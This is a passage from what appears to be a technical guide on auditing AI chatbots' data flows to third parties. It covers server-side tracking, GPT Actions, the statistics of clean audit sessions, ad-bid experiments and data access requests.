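DuckDuckGo's promises about deletion are equally hard to check. Its help page states that all the model providers have agreed to delete prompts and replies immediately after answering, but it lists exceptions, including that OpenAI and Anthropic may hold chats in short-term memory for up to an hour. The *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, updated on 1 October 2026, gives a limit of 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance. The 30 days may be an outer limit for models with weaker terms, but the help page applies immediate deletion to every provider. An auditor could ask DuckDuckGo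 which is right, but could not tell from the traffic.

A server can also add information that doesn't appear in the browser's requests. When Duck.ai's optional approximate location setting is on, DuckDuckGo guesses the nearest city from the user's IP address and includes it in the instructions for the model provider, then discards both the guess and the address. Someone in Leeds could search every request from the browser for "Leeds" and find nothing, even though the provider had received the city's name.

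### Contractors

Vendors also share data with contractors. DuckDuckGo has an outside moderation company check uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, even for models hosted by Tinfoil, which processes prompts in sealed hardware that Tinfoil itself cannot see into. The files go to the moderation company outside that protection. DuckDuckGo says the company does not receive the user's IP address, so the files presumably travel through DuckDuckGo's server, and a census of the device's traffic would miss the moderation company.

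Few vendors are that specific. heise's *Prompts, phone, location, social media* describes how Incogni, which sells a data-removal service, compared AI companies' privacy policies. Almost all the companies share prompts with "service providers", a term that could cover a firm that stores encrypted logs or one whose staff read conversations.

Incogni also found that Microsoft's policy allows it to share prompts with companies that carry out online advertising for it. Jazlan and colleagues saw no prompt text go from Copilot's page to a third party, which is consistent with that policy. Microsoft might not share prompts even though it is allowed to, and if it does, it can send them directly from its servers to those companies' servers, which traffic from the device would not show.

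### How a server reports a user to Meta

To learn which advertisements bring in customers, vendors that advertise report conversions (actions an advertiser values, such as a purchase) to the company that showed the advertisement. The Meta Pixel sends these reports from the browser, so a census records its requests. According to *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of how websites set up the Pixel, each event goes to facebook.com/tr. The browser may attach a cookie called c_user, which contains the person's Facebook user ID in plain text.

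Meta's Conversions API does the same job from the advertiser's server. If Maya Ortiz, the invented user from the earlier audit of Lark, buys a subscription, it works like this:

1. Her browser sends the order to larkchat.example, as it would for any purchase.
2. Lark's server writes an event, a short record of the purchase and the buyer.
3. The server adds a SHA-256 hash of her email address in lower case, the form that Meta's *Customer Information Parameters* requires.
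4. The server sends the event to graph.facebook.com, the address that Meta gives developers for this purpose.
5. Meta looks for a user whose details match. It can then credit the sale to an advertisement or add Maya to an audience for later ones.

Her browser does not need to contact Meta at any point, because Lark's server already has everything that goes into the event:

| Part of the event | How Lark's server got it |
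|---|---|
| Name and time of the event, such as "Purchase" | From the order |
| Hashed email address | From Maya's account |
| IP address and type of browser | From her browser's ordinary requests to Lark |
| Meta's browser number, in a cookie called _fbp | From the same requests, if the Pixel had set the cookie on Lark's domain |
| Event identifier | Lark's server or page made it up |

Meta uses the event identifier to match two reports of one purchase. The identifier does not by itself identify a person. A site that uses both the Pixel and the Conversions API reports each sale twice. According to Meta's *Server Event Parameters*, the site can give both reports the same identifier and event name, and Meta counts only one if they arrive within 48 hours of each other. The server may send its report up to seven days after the purchase.

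An event identifier in the Pixel's request suggests that the site's developers expected a matching report from the server, though they may never have set one up. If Lark removed the Pixel and kept the server's reports, the auditor would no longer see the identifier and the census would count one fewer third party, but Meta would still learn of the purchase.

Jazlan and colleagues recorded the _fbp cookie going to Facebook from six chatbots: Character.AI, ChatOn, Genspark, Manus, PolyBuzz and SeaArt. The cookie belongs to each chatbot's own domain, so the browser would normally send it to that chatbot's server too. Any of the six could then include it in a server event, but the recordings are not evidence that any of them does.

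Events can describe things other than purchases. Meta accepts event names that the advertiser invents, so a vendor could technically report "asked about heart medication" from its server. No recording of traffic from Maya's device could confirm or rule out such a report.

Companies other than Meta also accept such reports. In their study of SST-Guard, Jazlan and colleagues list similar services from Microsoft, TikTok, Reddit and Snapchat, and more recently from Netflix and OpenAI. Google Analytics also accepts reports directly from a server, through its Measurement Protocol. The researchers left these services out of their study because they require no code in the browser for SST-Guard to recognise.

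### How well does matching without the browser work?

In *Client-side and Server-side Tracking on Meta*, El fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Meta could recognise people from a server's report alone. They built websites that used both the Pixel and the Conversions API, and paid Facebook users in the United States to visit them. The Pixel sent its usual cookies. Their server sent only the visitor's IP address, browser type and a location estimated from the IP address, plus the _fbp cookie in some tests.

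Meta does not tell advertisers which visitors it has recognised, so the researchers asked it to show one advertisement to the people it had matched through the Pixel and another to those matched through the server. They ran each campaign for 20 days and counted the people reached. This undercounts matches because some matched people did not open Facebook during the campaign.

A person reached by the second advertisement might not be the one who visited the site. To check, the researchers recruited new visitors through an advertisement on Facebook. They then measured how many of the people Meta matched had been in that advertisement's audience.

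| Measure | Pixel | Conversions API |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors reached, Chrome on a computer | 42–46% | 44–51% |
| Visitors reached, Chrome on a phone | 61% | 34–51% |
| Correct matches, reports kept separate | 100% | 60% |
| Correct matches, reports combined | 81% | 65% |

Meta reached about as many computer users through the server as through the Pixel, but more than a third of the server's matches in the accuracy test were wrong. The two tests in the table covered different people, though. Most visitors in the accuracy test had IP addresses in developing countries, where people are more likely to share an address, and the server's reports reached only 16–20% of them. Matching may well be more accurate for the American visitors in the first test.

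It may also be more accurate for users of AI assistants, because a chatbot's vendor usually has an email address for every account holder, and El fraihi and colleagues sent none, hashed or otherwise. Their figures are closer to a minimum for what a vendor could achieve than to an estimate of what vendors do achieve. Meta seemed to rely mainly on the IP address, because the share reached was still 44% after they replaced each visitor's browser type with an obsolete one.

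Popular ad blockers stopped the Pixel from loading, but none of those tested blocked the browser's requests to the researchers' own server, even when the address contained the word "tracking". An ad blocker has no access to the later request from that server to Meta.

The researchers knew what their server had sent because they ran it. They describe detecting the Conversions API on other people's websites as "challenging, if not impossible".

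### Tools that the vendor's server calls

An assistant often needs an outside service, such as a weather service or a shop's catalogue, to answer a question. Two research teams studied this in GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT. A GPT's creator can give it Actions, which connect it to outside services. When a user types a request, the language model determines whether an Action would help and picks out the details the service requires. OpenAI's systems then send those details to the service. The user's browser contacts only ChatGPT, so a count of its third-party requests would not include the outside company.

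ChatGPT asks the user's permission before such a call, so users at least know one is coming. But *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) warns that they usually don't know why the GPT is making the call or which data it will share.

The researchers could study these calls without recording them because every Action has a written specification, which they could download from OpenAI. The specification lists each piece of information the service accepts and describes it in ordinary language so that the model can send the right data.

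Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, collected about 119,000 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions in them. They used GPT-4o to sort the Actions' data descriptions into 145 types, and human reviewers agreed with about 92% of its choices in a sample. Half of the Actions requested at least five items of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had any Actions, but 82.9% of the Actions in use came from a third party. The researchers identified third parties by comparing eTLD+1s, as a census does, but took the addresses from the Actions' specifications instead of recorded requests.

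Some of the third parties were advertisers. A recipe GPT called Healthy Chef had one Action that looked up recipes and another, from the advertising company Adzedek, that looked for suitable ads. The recipe service received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while Adzedek received the whole query, including health information. Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, collected keywords from the conversation and appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs that had Actions.

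Wu and colleagues also compared the specifications with the Actions' privacy policies and report that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected. That figure seems too high, because the examples in their results include Actions whose disclosures were all vague. But their automated check was right about 87% of the time, so it will also have marked down some adequate policies.

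*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) started from a collection of 343,122 GPTs, of which 5,286 had Actions with specifications that could be read reliably. These specifications contained 44,102 parameters, the blanks that the model fills in, and a trained classifier labelled 35% of them as sensitive or identifying. That category is broad, and a third of it consists of web addresses and the user's language, which often reveal little. More worryingly, 11.5% of all parameters could take the text of the conversation.

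The study found that 792 of the GPTs, or 15%, had policies that disclosed everything, but 753 of those requested no personal data, so they had little to disclose. Of the roughly 3,900 GPTs that did request personal data, 39, or about 1%, had policies that disclosed everything.

A specification shows what a service asks for, and the model might send less. Carrillo and colleagues therefore set up three small services of their own, connected them to GPTs as Actions, and printed whatever arrived:

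| Service | What it asked for | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | A location | Only the location the user had typed, with nothing added from the IP address |
| Conversation | The original text, with names removed | The whole prompt, with names included |
| CV builder | Contact details, salary, past jobs and more | Every requested detail that the prompt contained |

In the second and most important test result, the model sent personal information despite an instruction in the specification to replace sensitive details, such as names, with asterisks. Some creators evidently believe that such an instruction works.

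Three services are too few to show how often this happens. But because the researchers owned the receiving server, they could see what the vendor's server sent to it, which recordings from the device can't show. The method shows only that one extra step. Many GPTs use Zapier, which can pass data on to thousands of other services, and someone who runs a test service cannot see where Zapier sends a prompt next.

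## What does it prove when an audit finds no leak?

If Lark's page sends the title "Grapefruit and statins" to google-analytics.com even once, the auditor has proof that Lark can leak a title, however many later sessions are clean. A clean session proves much less, because Lark may leak only when the user reopens an old chat, accepts cookies, lives in a particular country or belongs to a group trying out a new design. To show that Lark never leaks titles, the auditor would have to test every condition in which a leak could occur.

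No auditor can test every condition, but a clean result is still useful if readers know which conditions the audit covered and how often a leak could occur without the auditor seeing it.

### Which action sets off the leak

Bekos and colleagues ran follow-up tests on nine chatbots that had leaked conversation text. They ran a separate session for each of five actions and asked the same question about nearby pharmacies in every session that involved a prompt.

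| Chatbot | Submit a prompt | Open an earlier chat | Delete a chat | Scroll | Click an unrelated button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genspark, Kimi, You.com, ZenoChat | Leak | Leak | None | Leak | Leak |
| DeepSeek | Leak | Leak | None | None | None |
| Writesonic | Leak | Leak | Leak | No result | No result |
| Manus, QuillBot | None | Leak | None | None | None |
| ChatOn | None | Leak | None | No result | No result |

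Six of the nine assistants leaked when the user submitted a prompt, and all nine leaked when the user opened an earlier chat. Manus, QuillBot and ChatOn would have passed a test that stopped at the first reply. The difference depends mostly on whether the chat already has a title when the tracking script sends its first report. Kimi, Genspark and DeepSeek set the title quickly enough for that report to include it. On Writesonic, even deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

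DeepSeek's results are odd, because the scrolling and clicking sessions also began with a prompt. The researchers may have counted only what followed the scroll or click. Or DeepSeek may set the title in time only sometimes, so repeating the same action would give different results.

Testing a single prompt sometimes revealed these leaks. Jazlan and colleagues, who stopped recording after the first reply, saw ChatOn send the prompt to Clarity and Manus send a keyword from the prompt to Intercom. They did not test QuillBot. Two of the three chatbots that showed no leak after a prompt in one study had therefore leaked after a prompt in another, only weeks apart.

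### How many clean sessions are enough?

Let p be the share of sessions in which a leak occurs, and assume that the sessions are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. The chance that one session is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the leak at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a leak occurs in 5% of sessions, an auditor has a 5% chance of seeing it in one session, a 64% chance in 20 sessions, and a 95% chance in 59. A user who starts three chats a day would trigger the same leak about once a week.

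An auditor who has seen only clean sessions can use the formula in reverse to ask how high p could still be. The usual method is to find the rate at which n clean sessions in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean sessions | Highest leak rate still possible, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
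| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For longer runs, the "rule of three" approximates the highest rate as 3/n, where n is the number of sessions. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The rule gives 15% for 20 sessions, close to the exact 14%, but a meaningless 300% for one session.

The 95% confidence level describes how often the method goes wrong. If the true rate were above 14%, fewer than one auditor in 20 would get 20 clean sessions. The confidence level is not the probability that the rate is below 14%, which would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

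Most of the chatbot audits ran one or two sessions per configuration. A chatbot that passed one session could still leak in most of the others, and a single clean session is little evidence against that. The main reason to expect the other sessions to be clean too is that a website normally runs the same scripts each time. Oliveira's team also saw consistent behaviour in its pilot tests.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every leak. If the search misses half the leaks because of how scripts encode the data, a leak in 5% of sessions is detected in only 2.5%, and the auditor needs 119 sessions instead of 59. If the script always uses an encoding that the search cannot decode, no number of sessions will reveal the leak.

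### Why more of the same sessions may add little

Suppose Lark's vendor tests a new analytics script on 5% of accounts, chosen at random, and the script sends the title to a tracker every time. If people use their accounts equally, 5% of all sessions leak, just as before. But a single account is either in the test group or outside it, so an auditor who runs 59 sessions on one account has a 5% chance of finding the leak, the same as with one session. Running one session on each of 59 accounts raises the chance to 95%. The n in the formula has to be the number of whatever the vendor varies at random, which here is accounts.

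Other conditions don't vary at random. If Lark loads the script only for visitors in the United States, an auditor in Spain could record a thousand sessions without seeing it load. The same problem arises if the leak requires a paid subscription, a particular version of the app, or a click on "accept all".

*Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies* (Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues, 2022) measured some of these effects on ordinary websites, using 4.5 million page visits across 24 combinations of browser, region and behaviour. Pages contacted an average of 6.9 trackers when the browser was in the United States, 5.6 in Japan and 4.5 in the European Union. Simple simulated interaction with the page raised tracking requests by 35%. On average, only 59% of the trackers a page contacted in either Chrome or Firefox were contacted in both.

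Cookie consent can matter even more. In one experiment in *Beyond the Landing Page*, an AI agent browsed 445 sites while the researchers logged its clicks. On the 69 sites that allowed a comparison, an average of 9.2 new third-party script domains appeared within ten seconds of a confirmed consent click, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click. An auditor who leaves the cookie banner alone would miss whatever those scripts do.

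The evidence on account type is weaker. Bekos and colleagues found that trackers received 24% of requests with a Gmail account and 19% with another, but they caution that the comparison rests on one session per account. On most platforms, titles or prompts also reached trackers more often with the Gmail account, but that too could be ordinary variation between sessions. Demir's team found that the number of tracking requests on a fixed set of pages varied by up to 27% over 12 days with no change in the set-up. Although they measured the number of tracking requests rather than trackers' share of all requests, their result suggests that a gap like the one between 19% and 24% could arise even if the email address had no effect.

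Bekos and colleagues tested the 17 specialised chatbots with Gmail accounts only. If the type of account affects whether a chatbot leaks data, the clean results among those 17 may not hold for people who registered with another email provider.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Two regions, three responses to the cookie banner, free and paid accounts, and a website and an app make 24 combinations. At 59 sessions each, that is 1,416 sessions, or 236 hours at ten minutes a session. It is more practical to start with the conditions most likely to produce a leak, such as accepting all cookies and reopening old chats, and then change one condition at a time. A clean result under those conditions is stronger evidence than one from a session in which the user rejected all cookies.

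### How repeatable are recordings of the same page?

Identical tests of ordinary websites usually find a similar number of third parties, but not exactly the same addresses. Zeber, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing*, ran 15 identical crawls of 1,000 popular sites at the same time from one server. The average number of third-party domains per site was 21.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between crawls. The third-party addresses loaded in two crawls of the same site typically overlapped by about 90%, but they matched exactly only 28% of the time.

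To find the source of such differences, Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues visited about 200,000 pages with five browser set-ups at nearly the same time (*On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, 2023). Of the page elements they recorded, 52% appeared in all five recordings and 24% in only one. One set-up did not interact with the page and so loaded far less, which explains some of the difference. But even between two identical set-ups, a quarter of the third-party elements that loaded further content did not load exactly the same content. Third parties supplied 90% of the elements that appeared only once, so the third-party content that matters most to a privacy audit is also the least stable part of a page.

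Repeated visits to a page can find domains that a single visit misses. In *Sound Methodology for Downloading Webpages* (2021), Indela and Levin loaded each of 982 popular sites 30 times in a row. On average, a single load found 76.4% of the domains found across all 30. They counted each subdomain separately, so the share of companies found in one load was probably higher. They also tried reloading a page until three loads in a row brought nothing new, which found 97.6% of the domains with fewer than half as many loads.

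That rule works well for listing the companies that regularly appear on a page, but it can easily miss an occasional leak, because three clean sessions are still consistent with a leak rate of up to 63%.

How many visits an auditor needs also depends on the claim. In *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021), making five visits instead of one raised the average number of trackers found per site from 6.5 to 7.8, but the share of sites with any tracker rose only from 69.1% to 70.0%. So one visit was nearly enough to learn whether a site used trackers, but not to list them all. On some pages, the count hardly varies between visits. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that 25 crawls of google.com each recorded 14 or 15 tracker requests before the crawler answered the cookie notice. After it rejected cookies, the count was usually 17 or 18 but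 once reached 24.

Traffic on ordinary websites varies partly because a different company may win the advertising auctions on each visit. Most chatbot pages carry few advertisements, so their traffic may well vary less. The chatbot audits included too few repeat sessions to confirm this.

### Does the test behave like a real visit?

Automated browsers and people's browsers encounter different trackers. Zeber's team compared a crawler with about 52,000 Firefox users who had agreed to share their browsing data. On popular sites, the crawler contacted a median of 11.6 third-party domains per visit, compared with 4.5 for the users' browsers. Some of the gap may exist because the crawler started each visit with an empty browser, while the users' browsers kept cookies and saved files.

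A crawler can contact more companies than people do and still miss some that people encounter. *Beyond the Landing Page* compared several crawlers with 26 volunteers on the same pages. Conventional crawlers found 58–68% of the tracker companies that the volunteers encountered. AI agents found 82–87%, but about half of what they recorded did not appear in the volunteers' visits. Much of this surplus came from staying on the pages longer. The volunteers' recordings lasted about seven seconds a page, while one agent's lasted 27 seconds. When the researchers cut that agent's recordings to the same length as the volunteers', its surplus disappeared. An auditor who closes the page as soon as the reply is complete may therefore miss reports sent afterwards.

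A failed test can also look like a clean result. On sites where the crawlers opened at least six pages, websites refused an ordinary automated Chromium browser on 0.2% of first pages but 10.4% of the next five pages. An error page contains few trackers, so an auditor who doesn't check for refusals could record it as clean. In the same study, one crawler failed to record responses on about 85% of the first pages it visited. The researchers noticed and excluded those pages from their comparisons of network traffic.

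Auditors can test whether their method detects leaks by creating one deliberately. They can set up a test page that sends a seeded value to a server they own, and open it during every session. If they can't find that value in the recorded traffic, then finding no leak from the assistant is not evidence that there was none.

Some scripts also look for signs of a test. *How gullible are web measurement tools* (2022) reports that about 14% of the front pages of 100,000 sites could detect OpenWPM, the crawler behind the million-site study, and that some scripts contained routines written specifically to find it. *Beyond the Landing Page* found that pages requested details of the device's graphics hardware on 45% of visits when automation software had launched the browser, but on 1% when the browser had started normally. Scripts from the same Google advertising addresses ran in both cases but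 requested these details only in the first. The likely purpose is to detect bots. Here the scripts collected more during the test, but a script could just as easily collect less.

A vendor that wanted to deceive auditors could switch off its trackers for new accounts with unusual email addresses. The chatbot audits contain no sign of this. Bekos and colleagues avoided one clue by typing their prompts by hand, but the automation software attached to their browser could still have revealed the audit. A sensible check would be to repeat a few sessions in an ordinary browser, on an account someone has used for months.

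### A clean result goes out of date

By the time Bekos and colleagues began testing separate actions, ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that had collected conversation text. All the tests took place within two weeks in May 2026, so the change apparently happened within that period. Two auditors who tested either site, one at the start of the two weeks and one at the end, could have published opposite findings that were both correct.

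Trackers can return just as quickly. A website's vendor can add a script without telling anyone, and the user has no version number to check. Zeber's team repeated a crawl 39 times over 54 days and found that most of the change came early. Between crawls up to a week apart, fewer than half of the addresses of device-fingerprinting scripts typically matched. The companies behind the scripts changed more slowly. Demir's team found that the number of tracking domains varied by only 3.5% over 12 days.

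An old audit that found no leak is weak evidence about the present, although one that found a leak still proves that it happened. Anyone who relies on a finding of no leak needs to repeat the test after each app update, or every few weeks for a website.

### What the auditor has to publish

Researchers often leave out the details that would show what a clean result covers. In a 2022 study, Demir's team checked 117 papers on web security and privacy against 18 reporting criteria. They found that 63% of the papers relied on measurements that were not repeated, 72% did not state where the test took place, and 31% did not name the software that visited the pages. Readers can manage without some of these details when an audit finds a leak, because the leak itself is on record, but they need them to interpret a finding of no leak.

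For an AI assistant, the auditor needs to publish at least the following:

| Detail | Why a clean result depends on it |
|---|---|
| Dates, and versions of the app, extension and browser | The vendor may since have added a tracker |
| Country and type of internet connection | Sites load different trackers in different places |
| Number of accounts, their age, email provider and tier | Many sessions on one account may amount to a single test |
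| Cookie choices and privacy settings | Some scripts load only after consent |
| Exact prompts, every action in order, and waiting times | Some leaks follow only one action |
| Sessions per combination, including failed and blocked ones | The number of valid sessions sets the highest leak rate still possible |
| Traffic that the auditor could not record or decrypt | A leak could be in that part |
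| Seeded values, encodings searched, and rules for sorting recipients | A leak in another form, or to an excluded company, would not count |
| Result of the deliberate leak | It shows that the recording and search worked |
| The recordings, with passwords and login cookies removed | Other people can search them again with better tools |

With these details, an auditor could report finding no third-party request that contained the prompt or title in any of the listed encodings in 20 sessions run in Spain between 1 and 5 December 2026, each on its own new free account, with all cookies accepted and an earlier chat reopened. If the sessions were independent, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that detectable leaks occur in at most 14% of such sessions. The result would not show what happens on paid accounts, in the mobile app or in another country.

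## What other evidence can show where the data goes?

Clean recordings, however many there are, don't show what the vendor's server does with a prompt. An auditor can learn more by looking for the effects of a data transfer or by asking the companies what data they hold. Some vendors also let outsiders check the software on their servers, and courts and regulators can demand internal records.

### Advertisements as a trace

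If companies use what people tell an assistant to choose advertisements, people who say different things should see different ones. An auditor can create matched accounts, give each a different history with the assistant, and compare the ads they receive or the prices advertisers offer to reach them. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, brought this method to voice assistants. They studied Amazon's Echo, a speaker that runs the Alexa assistant and outside apps called skills:

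1. They set up ten speakers, each with its own Amazon account, browser profile and IP address. Nine represented an interest, such as fashion or pets, and the tenth was a control.
2. On each of the nine, they installed the 50 skills with the most reviews in one category and played the skills' sample commands in a synthetic voice. The control speaker got no skills and heard no commands.
3. A router recorded which servers the speakers contacted, but encryption hid the contents.
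4. In browsers logged in to the ten Amazon accounts, they visited 200 websites that auction their advertising space inside the browser, where a researcher can read the bids. They made six rounds of visits after installing the skills and 25 more after playing the commands.
5. They compared bids only for spaces that loaded for all ten accounts, and visited the sites at the same time from the same location.

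Installing skills made no discernible difference to the bids. After the commands, all nine interest accounts attracted higher bids than the control:

| Account | Median bid per thousand views | Mean bid | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | |
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Connected Car | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.026 |
| Pets & Animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
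| Religion & Spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.030 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.030 |
| Fashion & Style | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 |
| Smart Home | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.225 |
| Wine & Beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.225 |
| Health & Fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two accounts' bids followed the same pattern. Six of the nine differences have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

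The paper's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, is misleading on its own because it compares the Health & Fitness account's highest bids with the control's average. The Health & Fitness account's average was only about twice the control's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Each interest also had only one account, so the p-values show that two accounts received different bids but not that the commands caused the difference. Even if the ten accounts had been interchangeable, the control would have had the lowest median one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same accounts had received similar bids in the six earlier rounds.

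The experiment did detect something a count of third parties would have missed. The Navigation & Trip Planners speaker contacted no company other than Amazon, yet its account later attracted significantly higher bids from advertisers.

The bids don't show how the information reached advertisers. Iqbal and colleagues found that 41 companies synced cookies with Amazon, and that these partners bid more on average than other advertisers on seven of the ten accounts. One of the seven was the control account, whose speaker had provided no information to share. Partners may therefore bid more for reasons unrelated to the Echo.

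The content of the ads was weaker evidence than the bids, because an ad can reach just one account without anyone having targeted its owner's interests. The researchers collected 20,210 ads and inspected 334 of them by hand. An ad for a dehumidifier appeared seven times, only to the Health & Fitness account, which had used a skill about air quality. But an ad for a Wi-Fi router appeared 12 times, only to the Religion & Spirituality account, with no apparent connection.

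### Repeating the experiment on chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, on its Free and Go plans. An ad inside ChatGPT can show only how OpenAI uses a conversation, because OpenAI can match an ad to a prompt without sending the prompt to anyone. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. To test whether conversations reach other companies, an auditor has to look at ads and bids on other websites, as the Echo researchers did.

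The first detailed study of ChatGPT's ads, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, tested neither possibility. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. More than 127,000 conversations produced 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The odds of receiving an ad were about 2% lower for each extra $1,000 of household income, or about 18% lower for each extra $10,000. Race had no statistically significant effect, though the researchers caution that their sample was too small to settle the question.

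This is evidence that ads do not reach all accounts equally, but the study cannot show why. The accounts may have contained different kinds of conversations, or advertisers may have targeted certain areas. To find out whether OpenAI uses earlier chats, a researcher would have to vary the chats and keep everything else about the accounts the same.

Published descriptions differ on whether OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads. OpenAI's account of its ad trial lists the current topic, past chats and past responses to ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that past chats and saved memories are not used. The user's settings may explain the difference. Search Engine Land describes one setting for personalised ads and another that lets ChatGPT use past conversations. An auditor could run the same test with each setting on and off,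 which would also show whether the settings work.

Several other things can change which ads appear:

- Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to its users. Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, tried the system by buying an ad. OpenAI's spokesperson said that advertisers need at least 25,000 matched users to target a list, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). An ad may therefore reflect a shop's customer list and not the conversation.
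- OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026, as Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reports. Accounts tested in different months are not comparable.
- Some ads have nothing to do with the topic, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026), so a few odd ads mean little.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of ads, so an auditor of Claude could compare only the ads on other sites.

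Suppose an auditor wants to test Wren, the invented vendor that secretly sells prompts. The auditor creates ten pairs of accounts and tosses a coin within each pair. One account spends a week asking about telescopes and the other about houseplants. Both then visit the same news sites, and the auditor counts ads for telescopes. If the conversations had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to lean either way, ignoring ties. The chance that all ten would lean towards the telescope account is

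(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

That result would be strong evidence that information from the conversations had reached advertisers. But the information might have travelled through a tracker on Wren's page. The auditor can check by repeating the test while blocking every third-party request during the conversations. If the telescope ads still appear, the information must have left through Wren's own domain, by a relay or from its server. The auditor still would not know which company bought it.

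A negative result proves little. Wren could sell prompts to an insurer that never advertises, or advertisers might not be running a telescope campaign that week. Test accounts can also be too unlike real people to interest anyone. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns that accounts following fixed rules behave too predictably, and proposes that AI agents run them instead.

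### Addresses that only one company knows

Bekos and colleagues registered some of their test accounts with an email address on their own mail server. An auditor with such a server can easily give every service a different address, such as k7v2q9x4@audit.example. If a stranger writes to that address, the auditor knows which service the address came from. Eight random letters and digits allow 2.8 trillion combinations, so a spammer is very unlikely to have guessed it. The auditor should also create a few addresses and give them to nobody. If those receive mail too, someone is guessing addresses or has broken into the server.

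This method revealed companies that Senol and colleagues had missed when they searched recorded traffic for email addresses. It works equally well for transfers between servers, because it relies only on the mail the auditor receives.

An email from a stranger shows that the address got out, but not how. The vendor may have sold it, a contractor may have misused it, or a thief may have stolen the vendor's customer list. The email also doesn't show whether the conversation got out, unless it mentions a subject the auditor discussed only with that assistant.

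The absence of mail is even harder to interpret, because most companies that receive an address have no reason to write to it. OpenAI says it gives marketing partners cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers to advertise its own products, but not conversations. A partner can't send mail to a hash, and the hash of a newly created address won't match any of the partner's existing users. An auditor who wants to detect matching should therefore first use the same address to open an account with the suspected recipient.

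### Asking the companies for their records

Privacy laws in many places let people ask a company for the data it holds about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally requires an answer within a month. The company must say why it processes the data and who receives it, or at least what kinds of recipient do. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must name the recipients if the person asks, unless it cannot identify them or can show that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. Under that ruling, Wren would have to name the data broker that buys its prompts.

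In the Echo study, Iqbal and colleagues asked Amazon three times for each account's data. Amazon took about 12 days on average to respond, and its files listed advertising interests for three of the nine interest accounts. The Fashion & Style account's interests included "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care". These files were Amazon's own record of interests for accounts whose only activity was with the speaker, whereas the bids had only suggested that someone was using the Echo commands. After the researchers released their findings, Amazon disclosed on its Alexa help pages that it uses such interactions to target ads.

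The same requests also showed that answers can be incomplete. In reply to the second request after the commands, Amazon supplied no file of advertising interests for five accounts. One of these was Health & Fitness, for which it had listed interests earlier. A further request did not produce the files. An outsider cannot tell whether Amazon had deleted the interests, had stopped inferring them, or had left them out.

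Auditors can test the reply to an access request better than ordinary users can, because they know what they sent. Suppose an auditor gives Wren 40 seeded prompts and the reply contains 30 of them. If the other ten still appear in the account's chat history, the reply is incomplete. A reply with all 40 accounts only for the data sent from the account, and could still omit inferences about the user or copies stored under another identifier.

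Asking the company that receives the data what it holds can expose a transfer that the vendor does not admit. Meta gives Facebook users a list of businesses that have reported their activity to it, either through the browser or from the business's own server. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, collected these lists from 709 volunteers for a study published in January 2024. The lists included 186,892 different companies in total, and an average of 2,230 per person. To test Wren, an auditor could register with the same email address at Wren and Facebook, block all requests from the browser to Meta, and check whether Wren later appears on the list. If it does, the report very probably came from a server.

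Wren may have sent data to Meta even if it does not appear in the activity Meta shows the user. Meta says that it does not show users all the activity it receives, such as some activity from when they were not logged in. The auditor also has to guess which recipients to ask, and a data broker may not recognise the auditor as someone in its files.

### What a test without a network shows

Some assistants run their language model on the user's phone or computer. An auditor can test this by switching off every network connection and asking a new question. If the assistant still answers, it did not need to send the prompt to the vendor.

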